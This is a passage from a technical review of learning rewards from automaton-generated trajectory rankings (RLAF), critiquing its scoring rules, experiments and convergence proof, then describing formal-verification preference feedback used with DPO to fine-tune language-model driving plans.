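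4. The program compares trajectories in pairs and prefers the one with the higher score. Equal scores count as a tie.
5. A reward model r̂((s, q), a) learns to give preferred trajectories higher returns. Its inputs are the environment state s, the automaton state q and the action a, so it is a reward function on the product MDP.
6. A standard algorithm trains the policy on r̂. Alinejad and colleagues use Q-learning on grids and TD3, a refinement of DDPG, in continuous worlds.

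The program can label all 499,500 pairs in a batch of 1,000 trajectories. The score only has to put trajectories in the right order, so scores of 20 and 6 produce the same label as scores of 7 and 6. Alinejad and colleagues stress that the score is not a reward.

RLAF assumes that somebody has already built the automaton. The same group had inferred one from recorded trajectories in an earlier paper, *Bidirectional End-to-End Framework for Transfer from Abstract Models* (Alinejad, Nwaorgu and colleagues, 2025).

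### Scoring a run by its subgoals

The first scoring rule is

score = w_s · N_s − w_d · d.

N_s is the number of subgoals the agent completed in the correct order, and d is the distance from the last state of the trajectory to the next subgoal, or to the final goal once the agent has completed every subgoal. On grids, d is the Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between two squares. In continuous worlds, it is the straight-line distance. The weights w_s and w_d are positive, and w_s should be much larger than w_d.

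In the key–chest–fire task, the subgoals are the key and the chest, and the chest is also the final goal. With w_s = 10 and w_d = 1, four runs get these scores:

| Run | N_s | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, then opens the chest | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Takes the key, stops 4 squares from the chest | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Never takes the key, stops 3 squares from it | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Walks to the chest without the key, which is 6 squares away | 0 | 6 | −6 |

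This order is sensible. The last run gets no credit for the chest because the automaton was still in q₀ when the robot reached it. The distance term also separates runs that completed the same number of subgoals. An accept-or-reject label would tie all unfinished runs, and early in training nearly every run is unfinished.

The rule treats a run that opens the chest after four steps the same as one that opens it after 400, so any preference for quick solutions has to come from discounting when the policy is trained. The rule also works properly only on whole runs, because the algorithm starts the automaton in its initial state each time. Alinejad and colleagues often speak of "trajectory segments", but a segment that began after the robot took the key would be scored as if the robot had never taken it.

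### A wall and a fire

Suppose two runs both have the key. The first ends on the square next to the chest but on the wrong side of a wall, so reaching the chest takes 11 steps. The second ends in an open corridor 4 steps from the chest. The first scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the second 10 − 4 = 6, so the program ranks the first higher even though it is further from finishing.

If d were the walking distance, the scores would be −1 and 6, and the preference would reverse. But the designer needs a map to compute walking distance, and in many problems the agent has to discover the layout. Alinejad and colleagues accept that simple distances may not be enough in complex domains and suggest learned cost functions or, for robot arms, distances along feasible movements. A run that opens the chest still scores 20 and beats both of these runs, so the error does the most harm when a batch contains few complete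 runs.

Fire is a more serious problem, because the formula has no term for violations. In the bad trajectory from earlier, the robot takes the key, walks through fire and ends at the chest. The automaton moves to q₃ at the fire and stays there, so reaching the chest doesn't count and N_s stays at 1. The robot is on the chest's square, so d is 0 and the score is 10. The safe run that stopped 4 squares short scores only 6, even though it could still have succeeded and the bad trajectory could not. If the program counted subgoals without checking for q₃, the bad trajectory would score 20, the same as the good one.

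A designer could fix this by adding a rule that ranks every run ending in q₃ below every run that doesn't. An advantage of using rankings is that this rule doesn't require a penalty size. The published algorithm has no such rule, and there was little reason to add one for the experiments, because all six tasks consist of subgoals to complete in a permitted order and their descriptions include no event that makes a run fail permanently.

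### Fitting the reward model

The reward model learns by minimising

L(θ) = sum over pairs of max(0, m − (R̂(preferred) − R̂(other))),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, R̂ is the discounted return of a trajectory under the model, and m is a positive number called the margin. This is a hinge loss. With m = 1, a pair contributes 0.8 if the preferred trajectory is ahead by only 0.2, and 2 if it is behind by 1. Once it is ahead by 1 or more, the pair contributes nothing and stops affecting the model. Ties never contribute.

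Methods that learn from people usually keep the Bradley–Terry model and its cross-entropy loss, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. This loss never reaches zero (a gap of 3 between two returns still leaves a loss of 0.05), so training keeps pushing the returns apart. The model also treats each answer as partly random, which suits judges who make mistakes and disagree. A program that applies a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so dropping the probabilities seems to lose little.

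In this small example, the fit sets lower bounds on the rewards but does not determine their exact values. Suppose the reward model assigns a for taking the key, b for opening the chest afterwards, and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9 and m = 1. The good trajectory takes the key at the second step and opens the chest at the fourth, so its return is 0.9a + 0.729b. A run that only takes the key, also at the second step, has a return of 0.9a, and a run that does neither has a return of 0. The loss on these three runs is zero whenever 0.9a ≥ 1 and 0.729b ≥ 1, that is, when a is at least about 1.11 and b is at least about 1.37.

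Rewards of 1.2 and 1.4 meet both conditions, and so do rewards of 100 and 1.4. Many reward functions remain even after the labels rule out many others, and which one the network learns depends on its initial weights and the other pairs in the batch. The paper's convergence theorem assumes, among other things, that the learned returns are close to the true ones.

The model also has to fit the labels using sums of rewards over the run, while the score depends on where the run ended. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Adalgeirsson and colleagues, 2024) studied a related mismatch in learning from people. Most methods assume that people judge a clip by the rewards collected in it. If people instead judge by regret, roughly how far the choices in the clip fell short of the best ones, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage rather than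 the reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse each action is than the best one available.

For RLAF, the mismatch looks milder. As long as no run touches fire, the score is a function Φ of the final pair (s, q) alone. A reward of γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) at each step, the same form as potential-based shaping, gives a run of T steps the return γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). This return ranks runs of equal length from the same start in the same order as the score, but the order can change when lengths differ. A run that scores −3 after ten steps would rank above one that scores −2 after two, because the factor γᵀ shrinks the longer run's negative score more. The model might learn another reward that orders such a pair correctly, but this one, the simplest candidate, does not.

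### Training once or in rounds

In the static variant, the reward model learns once from trajectories generated by a random policy, and the agent then trains on that fixed reward. This takes little computation, but a random policy seldom completes several subgoals in order, so most of the labels concern the first part of the task. Collecting human labels only at the start of training caused a similar problem for the Pong agent described earlier.

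The dynamic variant repeats the whole loop until the policy's performance is stable. In each round, the current policy produces new trajectories, the program labels them, the reward model updates and the policy trains again. As the agent improves, its runs reach later subgoals, so the labels cover more of the task. However, the reward keeps changing while the policy is learning from it, and Alinejad and colleagues report that the dynamic variant learns less steadily at first.

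### Scores from a teacher

The second scoring rule replaces subgoal counts and distances with values from a teacher, an agent that has already learned the same task in a simpler environment. *Automaton Distillation* (Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues, 2023; journal version by Nwaorgu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2026) introduced these values to speed up learning in new environments.

The teacher trains with ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP and records its steps. Each step belongs to one automaton transition (q, σ), where q is the automaton's state and σ is the set of propositions it reads. Q̄(q, σ) is the average of the teacher's Q-values over all recorded steps that belong to that transition. A new trajectory's score is the sum of Q̄ over its steps. Averages from a small grid can also be used to score trajectories in a larger one, because taking the key in q₀ is the same transition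 in both, even though their squares don't correspond.

Summing over every step has an awkward consequence. Suppose the averages are 0.5 for an empty step before the key, 1.4 for taking the key, 0.6 for an empty step with the key in hand and 1 for opening the chest. The good trajectory scores

0.5 + 1.4 + 0.6 + 1 = 3.5.

A run that takes the key at the second step and then wanders for eight more steps scores 0.5 + 1.4 + 8 × 0.6 = 6.7, so the program ranks wandering above finishing. This can happen whenever the average for empty steps is positive, and the formula does not prevent it.

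Alinejad and colleagues also offer a combined score,

w_s · N_s − w_d · d + w_q · (sum of Q̄ over the steps),

which they use in their transfer experiments. With weights of 10, 1 and 1, the good trajectory scores 23.5 and the wandering one at most 15.7, which restores the right order. A long enough walk would still overturn it.

In some experiments, the teacher's averages also enter the student's learning directly. Instead of the ordinary Q-learning target, the student's estimates move towards

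β · Q̄(q, σ) + (1 − β) · (ordinary target),

with β = ρⁿ, where ρ is a number below 1 and n counts how often the student has already met that transition. Singireddy and colleagues set ρ to 0.999, so the teacher's share drops to a half after about 700 visits and to 5% after about 3,000. They also proved, for Q-learning with a table, that the student still converges to the optimal values provided that the teacher's share fades to zero and the usual conditions hold.

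In their version, the teacher and the student learn from the same kind of reward. In RLAF, the ordinary target uses a reward from the learned reward model, whose scale depends on the margin m, while the teacher's values come from a different reward. Early in training, the student therefore averages two quantities in different units, which can distort its first estimates, though the effect shrinks as β decreases.

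### How much numerical design remains

Alinejad and colleagues say that RLAF eliminates manual reward engineering, which is partly true. The choice of margin m is mostly harmless, because if the model can represent any reward, doubling m doubles the rewards and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The weights matter only through their ratio, and any ratio above a certain threshold gives the same labels. By contrast, raising the penalty for fire in a reward machine from 1 to 5 could change the robot's route.

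The threshold still depends on the environment. On a 7 × 7 grid with the key in one corner and the chest in the opposite one, a run that ends on the key's square scores 10 − 12 = −2 with the weights used above. A run that stops one square short of the key scores −1, so the program ranks it above the run that reaches the key. To prevent this, w_s/w_d must exceed the largest possible distance minus 1, which is 7 on a 5 × 5 grid, 13 on an 8 × 8 grid and 37 on a 20 × 20 grid. A designer can calculate this threshold in advance, or avoid the weights entirely by comparing subgoal counts first and distances only when the counts are equal. Alinejad and colleagues do neither, and they do not report their values of w_s, w_d or m.

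Choosing the distance measure takes more judgement than choosing the weights. As the wall example shows, a poor distance measure produces wrong labels however large w_s is. The designer also has to decide what counts as the next subgoal. The paper's algorithm uses a single ordered list, but in one task the agent may collect wood and iron in either order, and the paper doesn't explain which of them d measures the distance to when the agent has neither.

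The second scoring rule still depends on hand-chosen numerical rewards, because the teacher needs a reward of its own. The paper suggests giving the teacher +1 for each subgoal and −0.1 for every other step. These values determine the averages on which the student's labels depend.

### The experiments

The evidence for RLAF comes from a single preprint, which appears to have no peer-reviewed version or independent replication as of October 2026. Work on preferences and automata continues in other directions. In *PALS*, for example, Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues start from a source of preferences and learn an automaton that serves as the agent's policy.

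Alinejad and colleagues tested six tasks:

| Task | World | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft Iron Sword Quest | 5 × 5 grid | Gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine iron, craft a sword |
| Dungeon Quest | 7 × 7 grid | Fetch a key, take a sword from a chest, collect a shield, defeat a dragon |
| Blind Craftsman | 6 × 6 grid | Alternate between collecting wood and visiting a factory until it has made three tools, then go home |
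| Minecraft Building Bridge | 8 × 8 grid | Collect wood and iron in either order, then use them at the factory |
| Mountain Car Collection | 20 positions on hilly terrain | Collect three items in order and reach a base station on limited energy |
| Warehouse Robotics | 6 × 8 floor, with a 12-dimensional state | Fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, pick up an item, deliver it |

They also made continuous versions of the four grids, in which the agent moves on a plane with real-valued coordinates. They compared the static and dynamic variants with four other methods:

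| Baseline | Rewards, as the paper describes them |
|---|---|
| Known reward function | +3 for a subgoal in order, −1 for one out of order, +9 for reaching the goal with every subgoal complete, −3 for reaching it otherwise, −0.1 per step |
| Distillation with reward shaping | +1 for a subgoal, −0.1 for any other step |
| Reward machine | +1 for valid progress, −0.1 per step (main text); +5 for a subgoal, −1 for one out of order, +10 at the end, −0.1 per step (appendix) |
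| LPOPL | −0.1 per step, +10 for completing the task, plus potential-based shaping |

The preferred measure, used to gauge learning efficiency, is the reward an agent earns relative to the total number of steps it has taken. On two of the four grids, the dynamic variant did best after enough training. On the other two, both variants were "competitive" and often ahead of the baselines. In the continuous versions, the dynamic variant led as training went on, and both variants beat the known reward function and the shaped rewards. Both also beat every baseline on Mountain Car Collection and in the warehouse.

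To test transfer, Alinejad and colleagues trained teachers on the original grids and students on larger ones (10 × 10, 15 × 15, 12 × 12 and 20 × 20) with more obstacles or moved subgoals. Students that used the teacher's values consistently learned more efficiently than those that did not. This agrees with Singireddy and colleagues' earlier finding that such values shorten training in new environments.

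The warehouse and Mountain Car tasks are meant to show that the method scales beyond grids. They are a weak test of how it handles history because their states already contain much the same information that the automaton is meant to supply. The warehouse state includes a completion flag for each of four subtasks and a measure of overall progress, and the Mountain Car state records which of the three items the agent is carrying. All six tasks also let the agent observe the full state. An appendix describes an untested scoring rule for agents with partial information, which gives credit for reducing uncertainty.

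### Do higher scores mean better runs?

Alinejad and colleagues checked the teacher-based scores on 200 trajectories from Dungeon Quest. The scores correlated strongly with the reward each trajectory had earned (r = 0.87) and with the number of subgoals it had completed (rank correlation ρ = 0.92).

However, the formula they cite for these scores is the combined one, which includes the number of completed subgoals through the term w_s · N_s, so the scores would almost certainly correlate with that number. The correlation with reward may have the same cause if the agent is rewarded for completing subgoals, as it is under the known reward function.

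Their second check is more informative. They scored 200 partial trajectories using only the sum of the teacher's values. They then ran a trained policy 50 times from the end of each trajectory and counted how often it completed the task. The score correlated with later success at r = 0.84 and with later reward at r = 0.85. Runs from endpoints with above-median scores succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the rest. The paper describes this as a 29% higher success rate, which is a relative difference; the absolute difference is 21 percentage points.

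So in this environment the sum of teacher values tracks real progress, and the preference for wandering did not dominate. A plain count of completed subgoals would be a useful comparison on the same test, since an agent that has already done most of the work is more likely to finish. The check covers only one of the six tasks.

### How fair the comparison is

Alinejad and colleagues present the main comparison as learning curves but don't give the number of random seeds, confidence intervals or final success rates in the text, so it's hard to judge how much of the difference between methods is chance. They also don't say which reward the curves plot, and each method trains on a different one. If every curve shows the method's own reward, the heights are not comparable, because an agent that earns 5 per subgoal will look better than one that earns 1 for the same behaviour. If every curve shows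 the known reward function, one of the baselines trained on the quantity being plotted. RLAF could beat that baseline by learning faster, but not by having a better objective.

The baselines raise doubts. The paper's two descriptions of the reward machine differ by a factor of five in the reward for a subgoal. If the main text is right, the reward machine is almost identical to "distillation with reward shaping", another of the four baselines. Under either description, the agent learns with the ordinary Q-learning update, and the paper describes no counterfactual updates, which were the reason reward machines did so well in the work of Toro Icarte and colleagues.

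The appendix says that in the LPOPL baseline, automaton states closer to acceptance should have a higher potential, but the printed formula sets the potential equal to the number of transitions still needed. For the key–chest–fire automaton, that gives 2 in q₀, 1 in q₁ and 0 in q₂. With γ = 0.9, the shaping term is 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 when the agent takes the key and 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 when it wanders without it, so the agent gets a lower immediate reward for making progress. A missing minus sign would explain the formula, and the experiments may well have used the correct version. If they used the printed one, the optimal policy would still be the same, by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, but learning would probably be much slower.

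It is also unclear whether this baseline is LPOPL. Alinejad and colleagues expand the name as "Logic-Guided Policy Optimization" and credit it to one paper in the main text and a different one in the appendix. In *Exploiting Contextual Structure to Generate Useful Auxiliary Tasks* (2023), the name stands for "LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning". That method rewrites a formula as the agent satisfies parts of it, learns a separate set of Q-values for each remaining subtask, and updates all of them at every step. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) credits the use of such rewriting in reinforcement learning to Toro Icarte and colleagues, but neither of the papers cited for the baseline is theirs. The RLAF appendix describes a different algorithm, potential-based shaping on a DFA.

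No baseline learns from human labels, so the experiments cannot show whether an automaton's preferences are better or worse than a person's. The researchers could have trained the same reward model on imperfect labels without recruiting anyone. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) used a program to imitate several users with different tastes, then altered 16% of its labels in one condition and 28% in another.

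Perhaps the largest difference is that RLAF's first scoring rule uses the location of the next subgoal, while none of the baseline rewards includes a physical distance. Even the LPOPL potential counts only automaton transitions, so it stays constant while the agent crosses the grid. RLAF might therefore learn faster simply because its labels contain information about which way to walk. Rewarding the agent directly for each change in the score, without rankings or a reward model, would test this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

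## Whether a ranking of trajectories is enough to fix good behaviour

The experiments cover only six tasks, so a general case for RLAF has to come from theory. Alinejad and colleagues prove that the learned policy is nearly optimal for the true objective in any finite product MDP if four premises hold. One premise is that the learned returns are close to the true ones, which comparisons alone cannot guarantee.

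### The theorem and its proof

Write R*(τ) for the true value of a trajectory τ and R̂(τ) for its return under the reward model. The theorem assumes:

- **Consistent preferences.** Whenever the automaton's scores favour τ₁ over τ₂, R*(τ₁) exceeds R*(τ₂) by at least a fixed positive number δ₀.
- **Sufficient expressivity.** Some reward function on the product MDP puts the relevant trajectories in the same order as R*.
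- **Accurate training.** Given enough labelled pairs, minimising the ranking loss makes |R̂(τ) − R*(τ)| ≤ ε_r for most trajectories from the distribution that supplied the pairs, with probability at least 1 − ζ.
- **Persistent exploration.** Q-learning with a table tries every action in every product state infinitely often.

Let V(π) be the average of R* over the runs of policy π, and V̂(π) the average of R̂. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − ζ, the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* by at most ε_r + ε_t.

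The proof is short. Persistent exploration makes Q-learning converge to a policy with the highest possible V̂. Three inequalities then give the result:

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε_t ≥ V̂(π*) − ε_t ≥ V(π*) − ε_r − ε_t.

The middle step holds because π̂ is optimal for the learned reward. The outer two steps replace one return with the other, which adds an error term of ε_t on the learned policy's runs and ε_r on the optimal policy's runs.

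If R̂ were within ε_r of R* on every trajectory, replacing one with the other would add at most ε_r to the loss each time, and the total loss would be at most 2ε_r. But the theorem assumes this closeness only for most trajectories. The remaining error is ε_t, and no premise limits its size. Every policy falls short of the best one by some finite amount, so the theorem guarantees little unless ε_t is small.

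The consistency premise is also strong enough to rule out the most natural true objective, which is 1 for an accepted run and 0 for a rejected one. RLAF prefers a run that stops near the chest with the key to one that never finds the key. Both score 0 on that objective, but the premise requires a gap of at least δ₀. R* must therefore value partial progress, down to a single square of distance, and a policy that is nearly optimal for R* need not be the one most likely to complete the task.

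### One order, two policies

Most of the argument assumes that training brings the learned reward R̂ close to R*, but the ranking loss does not ensure this. Once every preferred trajectory is ahead by the margin m, the loss is zero for both R̂ and 2R̂, and they can't both be close to R*. Doubling all the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but stretching some gaps between trajectories more than others can change it.

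Suppose the robot has the key, and the only way to the chest is a passage that catches fire half the time. It can go through or stay where it is:

| Outcome | True value | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the chest | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps the key but never reaches the chest | 9 | 1 |
| Touches fire | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring discounting, going through is worth 5 in both columns. Staying is worth 9 under the true reward but only 1 under the learned reward, so the trained robot goes through and gets 4 less true reward on average than if it had stayed. Both columns rank the outcomes in the same order with gaps of at least 1, so with m = 1 both have a ranking loss of zero, and more labels on these outcomes would not help. If the passage is safe with probability p, going through is better than staying when p is above 0.9 under the true reward, but the threshold is only 0.1 under the learned reward.

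The example is consistent with the theorem. The learned return for keeping the key is wrong by 8, so ε_r is 8 and the bound allows an even larger loss than the one in the example. The example shows that the bound can be useless even when the ranking is perfect.

An appendix to the RLAF paper estimates how many labelled pairs the reward model needs, but this does not fill the gap. The proof treats each pair as a yes-or-no classification problem, so it limits only the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is zero in the example. The standard result behind the estimate also assumes independent examples, whereas the pairs in a batch all reuse the same runs.

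Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data the same. They conclude that error-free comparisons contain only ordinal information, which is "insufficient in stochastic environments". Preferences between gambles would be enough to find an optimal policy, because they determine the reward up to rescaling, potential-based shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions, none of which affects which policy is best.

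An automaton reads one run at a time, so it cannot compare a certain outcome with a gamble, as a person can when asked whether they would rather keep a key or take a 50% chance of opening a chest. A program could rank batches of runs by their average score, but that ranking would depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

Comparing only accepted runs with rejected ones would not necessarily solve the problem. A reward that gives one amount for every success and a smaller amount for every failure favours the policy most likely to succeed, but RLAF's loss ignores ties, so nothing forces all successes to have the same return. If the model gives 10 to success by one route, 2 to success by another and 0 to failure, a half chance of success by the first route has a higher expected return (5) than certain success by the second (2).

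### What disagreement reveals

Human labels can contain the missing information because people are inconsistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a proportion p of answers favour the better trajectory, the gap between the two returns is ln(p/(1 − p)). With the true values above, about 73% of answers would favour opening the chest over keeping the key, and 99.99% would favour keeping the key over touching fire. The learned returns would swap these percentages. Enough labels would therefore distinguish two rewards that an error-free ranking cannot. A deterministic automaton always gives the same answer for the same pair, so p is 1 regardless of the size of the gap.

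Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this kind, made between all possible trajectory fragments, determine the reward of every transition that can occur. They stress that this depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Telling a gap of 9 from a gap of 11, for example, requires telling an error rate of one in 8,000 answers from one in 60,000. If a judge also presses the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the gap, those errors provide no information about its size.

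Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of error in *B-Pref*. They used scripted teachers, which are programs that compare clips using a known reward, as Christiano and colleagues' synthetic oracle did. One teacher always answers correctly, one draws its answers from the Bradley–Terry model, and one reverses 10% of its correct answers. Lee and colleagues trained two preference-learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with correct labels and often poorly with either kind of error.

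The Bradley–Terry teacher's labels are the most informative in theory, but agents trained on them often did poorly in practice. The agents had budgets of 500 to 20,000 labels, and at that scale the noise probably hurt learning more than the extra information helped.

The error-free teacher's success does not carry over directly to RLAF. The clips it compared were only 25 or 50 steps long and could come from any part of a run, and the tasks gave frequent rewards. Comparing such clips can indirectly reveal the relative sizes of rewards. If a clip with one large reward beats a clip with three small ones but loses to a clip with four, the large reward is worth between three and four small ones. Skalse and colleagues show that in some MDPs the order of all trajectory fragments determines the reward up to scale. RLAF compares whole runs from the start, and its first scoring rule depends on where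 each run ended, so its labels provide less information about reward sizes.

Another of Lee and colleagues' teachers labelled two clips equal when their rewards were close. On the harder walking task, this teacher was more useful than the error-free one. An "equal" label indicates that the gap is small, and training on it with the cross-entropy loss pulls the two returns together. In the example, an "equal" label for opening the chest and keeping the key would penalise the gap between the returns of 10 and 1. RLAF could use such labels with a different loss, but somebody would have to decide how close counts as equal.

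### Supplying the sizes, or doing without them

The automaton scores already have magnitudes, such as the 20, 6 and −3 of the earlier runs, but the existing margin m sets the same minimum gap for every pair. The loss could instead require the returns of two trajectories to differ more when their scores differ more. The designer would then have to calibrate the weights w_s and w_d, which is the kind of work ranking was meant to avoid.

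A program could also imitate human inconsistency by drawing its labels from the Bradley–Terry model, with the scores in place of returns. With enough labels, the reward model would recover the differences between the scores, but the designer already supplied those, so the noise would add no information.

A better defence is that many environments involve little chance. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a deterministic environment, two reward functions that rank all trajectories in the same order have the same optimal policies. Without chance, the agent only has to find the best available trajectory and never has to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome. The descriptions of the six RLAF tasks mention no random outcomes, so the gamble problem may not arise in those tasks.

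A little randomness is often harmless too. If the passage catches fire only one time in 20, going through is worth 9.5, which is better than staying, by both the true values and the learned returns. But the theorem requires the right order for all trajectories, including those that start partway through the task, and a batch of sampled runs gives only part of that order.

### Runs without labels

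Even in a deterministic environment, the proof has another gap. It assumes the reward model is accurate on the trajectories that supplied the labels, but the inequalities require accuracy on runs of the learned and optimal policies, which may look quite different. A reward model that is badly wrong about one sampled run in 10,000 is still accurate for most, yet the learned policy could produce that kind of run every time. This is a real danger because training favours whatever the model overrates.

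The static variant is the most exposed because its trajectories come from a random policy. Suppose a task has six subgoals, and the policy has a 0.1 probability of completing each one once it has completed those before it. In 1,000 runs, about one completes the third subgoal, and the chance that any run completes all six is about one in 1,000. The labels then contain almost no information about the last three subgoals, so the rewards there depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

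Alinejad and colleagues argue in an appendix that the time random exploration needs to complete a task can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions of a continuous environment. They claim that guidance from the automaton avoids this, but the static variant collects its labelled runs before there is any guidance. The persistent-exploration premise doesn't help either, because it concerns Q-learning after the reward model has been trained, and exploration at that stage produces no new labels.

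The dynamic variant closes part of the gap. If the reward model overrates a kind of run, the policy starts to produce it, the program labels it, and the next round of training can correct the mistake. Runs that the model underrates are not corrected this way, because the policy avoids them. The algorithm stops when performance is stable, so it can stop on a mediocre route. The last inequality in the proof holds only if the model gives an accurate return for the optimal policy's runs, and the agent may never have produced such a run. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward, so it does not show that repeated rounds of training converge.

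Lee and colleagues note that a random policy's behaviour varies too little for a teacher to convey much. Their method PEBBLE therefore starts by rewarding the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. RLAF could start the same way.

Another bound in the RLAF appendix avoids sampling by assuming a limit ε_r on the error of every single reward. It says that the learned policy's value is within

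2ε_r/(1 − γ)² + 2γᴴ/(1 − γ)

of the best, where H is the largest number of automaton transitions needed to reach acceptance. For the key–chest–fire task, H is 2. With γ = 0.99, the second term alone is 196, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than 100. Oddly, the bound also becomes tighter as a task requires more transitions.

### What a learned reward adds when the automaton is known

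Researchers usually use a scripted teacher in place of a person while they test a learning method. The known reward also lets them measure how well the trained agent performs. *B-Pref* helped to standardise this practice, and *RIME* (2024) reuses several of its teacher definitions. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes generating preferences from a hidden reward as standard for controlled evaluation. In RLAF, no person later replaces the automaton, so there must be another reason to learn a reward from its rankings.

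The best evidence that ranking trajectories can help comes from Memarian and colleagues. Their method ranks the agent's runs by the environment's existing reward, learns a new reward from the rankings, and trains the agent on that. They tested it on six simulated locomotion tasks in which the environment's reward arrived only once every 20 steps. The agent learned faster than one trained on the delayed reward in all six tasks, and in five it did about as well as one that received the environment's reward at every step. The rankings added no outside information, so the benefit came from spreading credit over individual steps. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks did not strictly meet their theorem's assumptions.

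An automaton that only accepts or rejects gives an even more delayed signal, so a learned reward might help in the same way. A neural network may also learn useful features of the environment that a designer would not think to include.

A known automaton also allows methods with firmer guarantees. The designer could give a reward of 1 for completing the task and use RLAF's score as a shaping potential, set to 0 at the end of the episode, so the agent would still get information about subgoals and distances. Misleading information, such as a distance measured through a wall, could slow learning but would not change the optimal policy, even in a stochastic environment. Memarian and colleagues decided against using their learned reward as a potential because the agent can "learn away" the effect over time. Replacing the reward worked well in their experiments, but it gives up the guarantee that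 the optimal policy stays the same.

Alinejad and colleagues also argue that their learned reward is denser than a reward for the final goal, because the agent receives it at each transition between automaton states. A reward machine that rewards each subgoal is just as dense, so their argument supports using the automaton's structure but not learning a reward from rankings.

If partial success is worth nothing, a reward of 1 for acceptance already defines the objective, apart from the effect of discounting, and a learned reward can at best make training faster. If partial success has some value and the environment involves chance, somebody has to decide how much it is worth compared with full success, because the ranking does not specify this.

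## Ranking a language model's plans by formal verification

RLAF's automaton evaluates a run after the agent has produced it. A language model can write a whole plan in advance, and a program can check every run the plan might lead to. The program can then label whichever of two plans passes more checks as the better one, and the language model can train on these labels.

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, did this with driving instructions. Their method has six steps:

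1. The researchers ask a language model for the steps of a driving task, such as turning right at a traffic light, and sample several responses.
2. The language model rewrites each response in a fixed vocabulary of ten propositions, such as *car from left*, and four actions: stop, go straight, turn left and turn right.
3. An existing algorithm, GLM2FSA, turns the rewritten steps into a controller. This is a finite automaton with one state per step, which reads the propositions that are currently true and outputs an action.
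4. A model checker, a program that tests whether every possible run of a system satisfies a temporal-logic formula, checks the controller against 15 traffic rules.
5. For each pair of responses to the same task, the program prefers the one whose controller satisfies more rules.
6. The language model trains on these pairs.

Here the automaton represents the plan, and the specification is a list of LTL formulas. The researchers also gave the checker, NuSMV, a world model describing what can happen at each of several kinds of junction, such as a traffic light, a two-way stop sign and a roundabout. Each world model is an automaton whose states are combinations of propositions and whose transitions show which combinations can follow which. Joining a world model to the plan's automaton gives pairs (p, q) of a road situation and a step of the plan, much as in the product MDP but without probabilities.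 NuSMV explores all runs from every possible starting situation. If a formula fails, it returns a counterexample, a run that violates the formula.

### A car that arrives after the check

Before fine-tuning, the language model's plan for a right turn was roughly to watch the traffic light and move forward if it was green, then look for cars from the left, check for pedestrians on the right if no cars were coming, and turn right if there were no pedestrians.

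It reads like ordinary driving advice, but the checker found a run in which it fails. Just after the vehicle has checked for pedestrians, the light turns red and a car comes from the left. The controller has already passed the step at which it looks left, so it turns into the car's path. This breaks the rule

G((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ¬turn right).

Yang and colleagues argue that a person inspecting the plan would be unlikely to notice this case. That seems right, because each step is sensible on its own and the fault arises only between steps. After fine-tuning, the model put both checks into the condition for turning: if no car is approaching from the left and no pedestrian is on the right, turn right. The new controller satisfied all 15 rules.

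### Direct preference optimisation

To train on the pairs, Yang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for human preferences. For a language model, the older approach with a learned reward r maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the language model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

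The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is expensive to compute because it sums over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

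−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))),

averaged over all pairs. The language model can minimise this directly, without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning.

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Suppose β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The difference inside σ is then 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.69, the predicted probability of the correct preference is 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly change its weights the most.

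The labels record which of two plans satisfies more rules, but not how many more. A plan that satisfies 15 rules gets the same label against one that satisfies 14 as against one that satisfies three. This matters less here than when an RLAF agent faces a gamble, because the checker has already covered everything the world model allows to happen after the language model chooses a plan, so a ranking is enough to identify the best plan. However, the checker ignores probabilities, so a plan fails a rule if any possible run breaks it, however unlikely that run is.

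### From nine rules to more than thirteen

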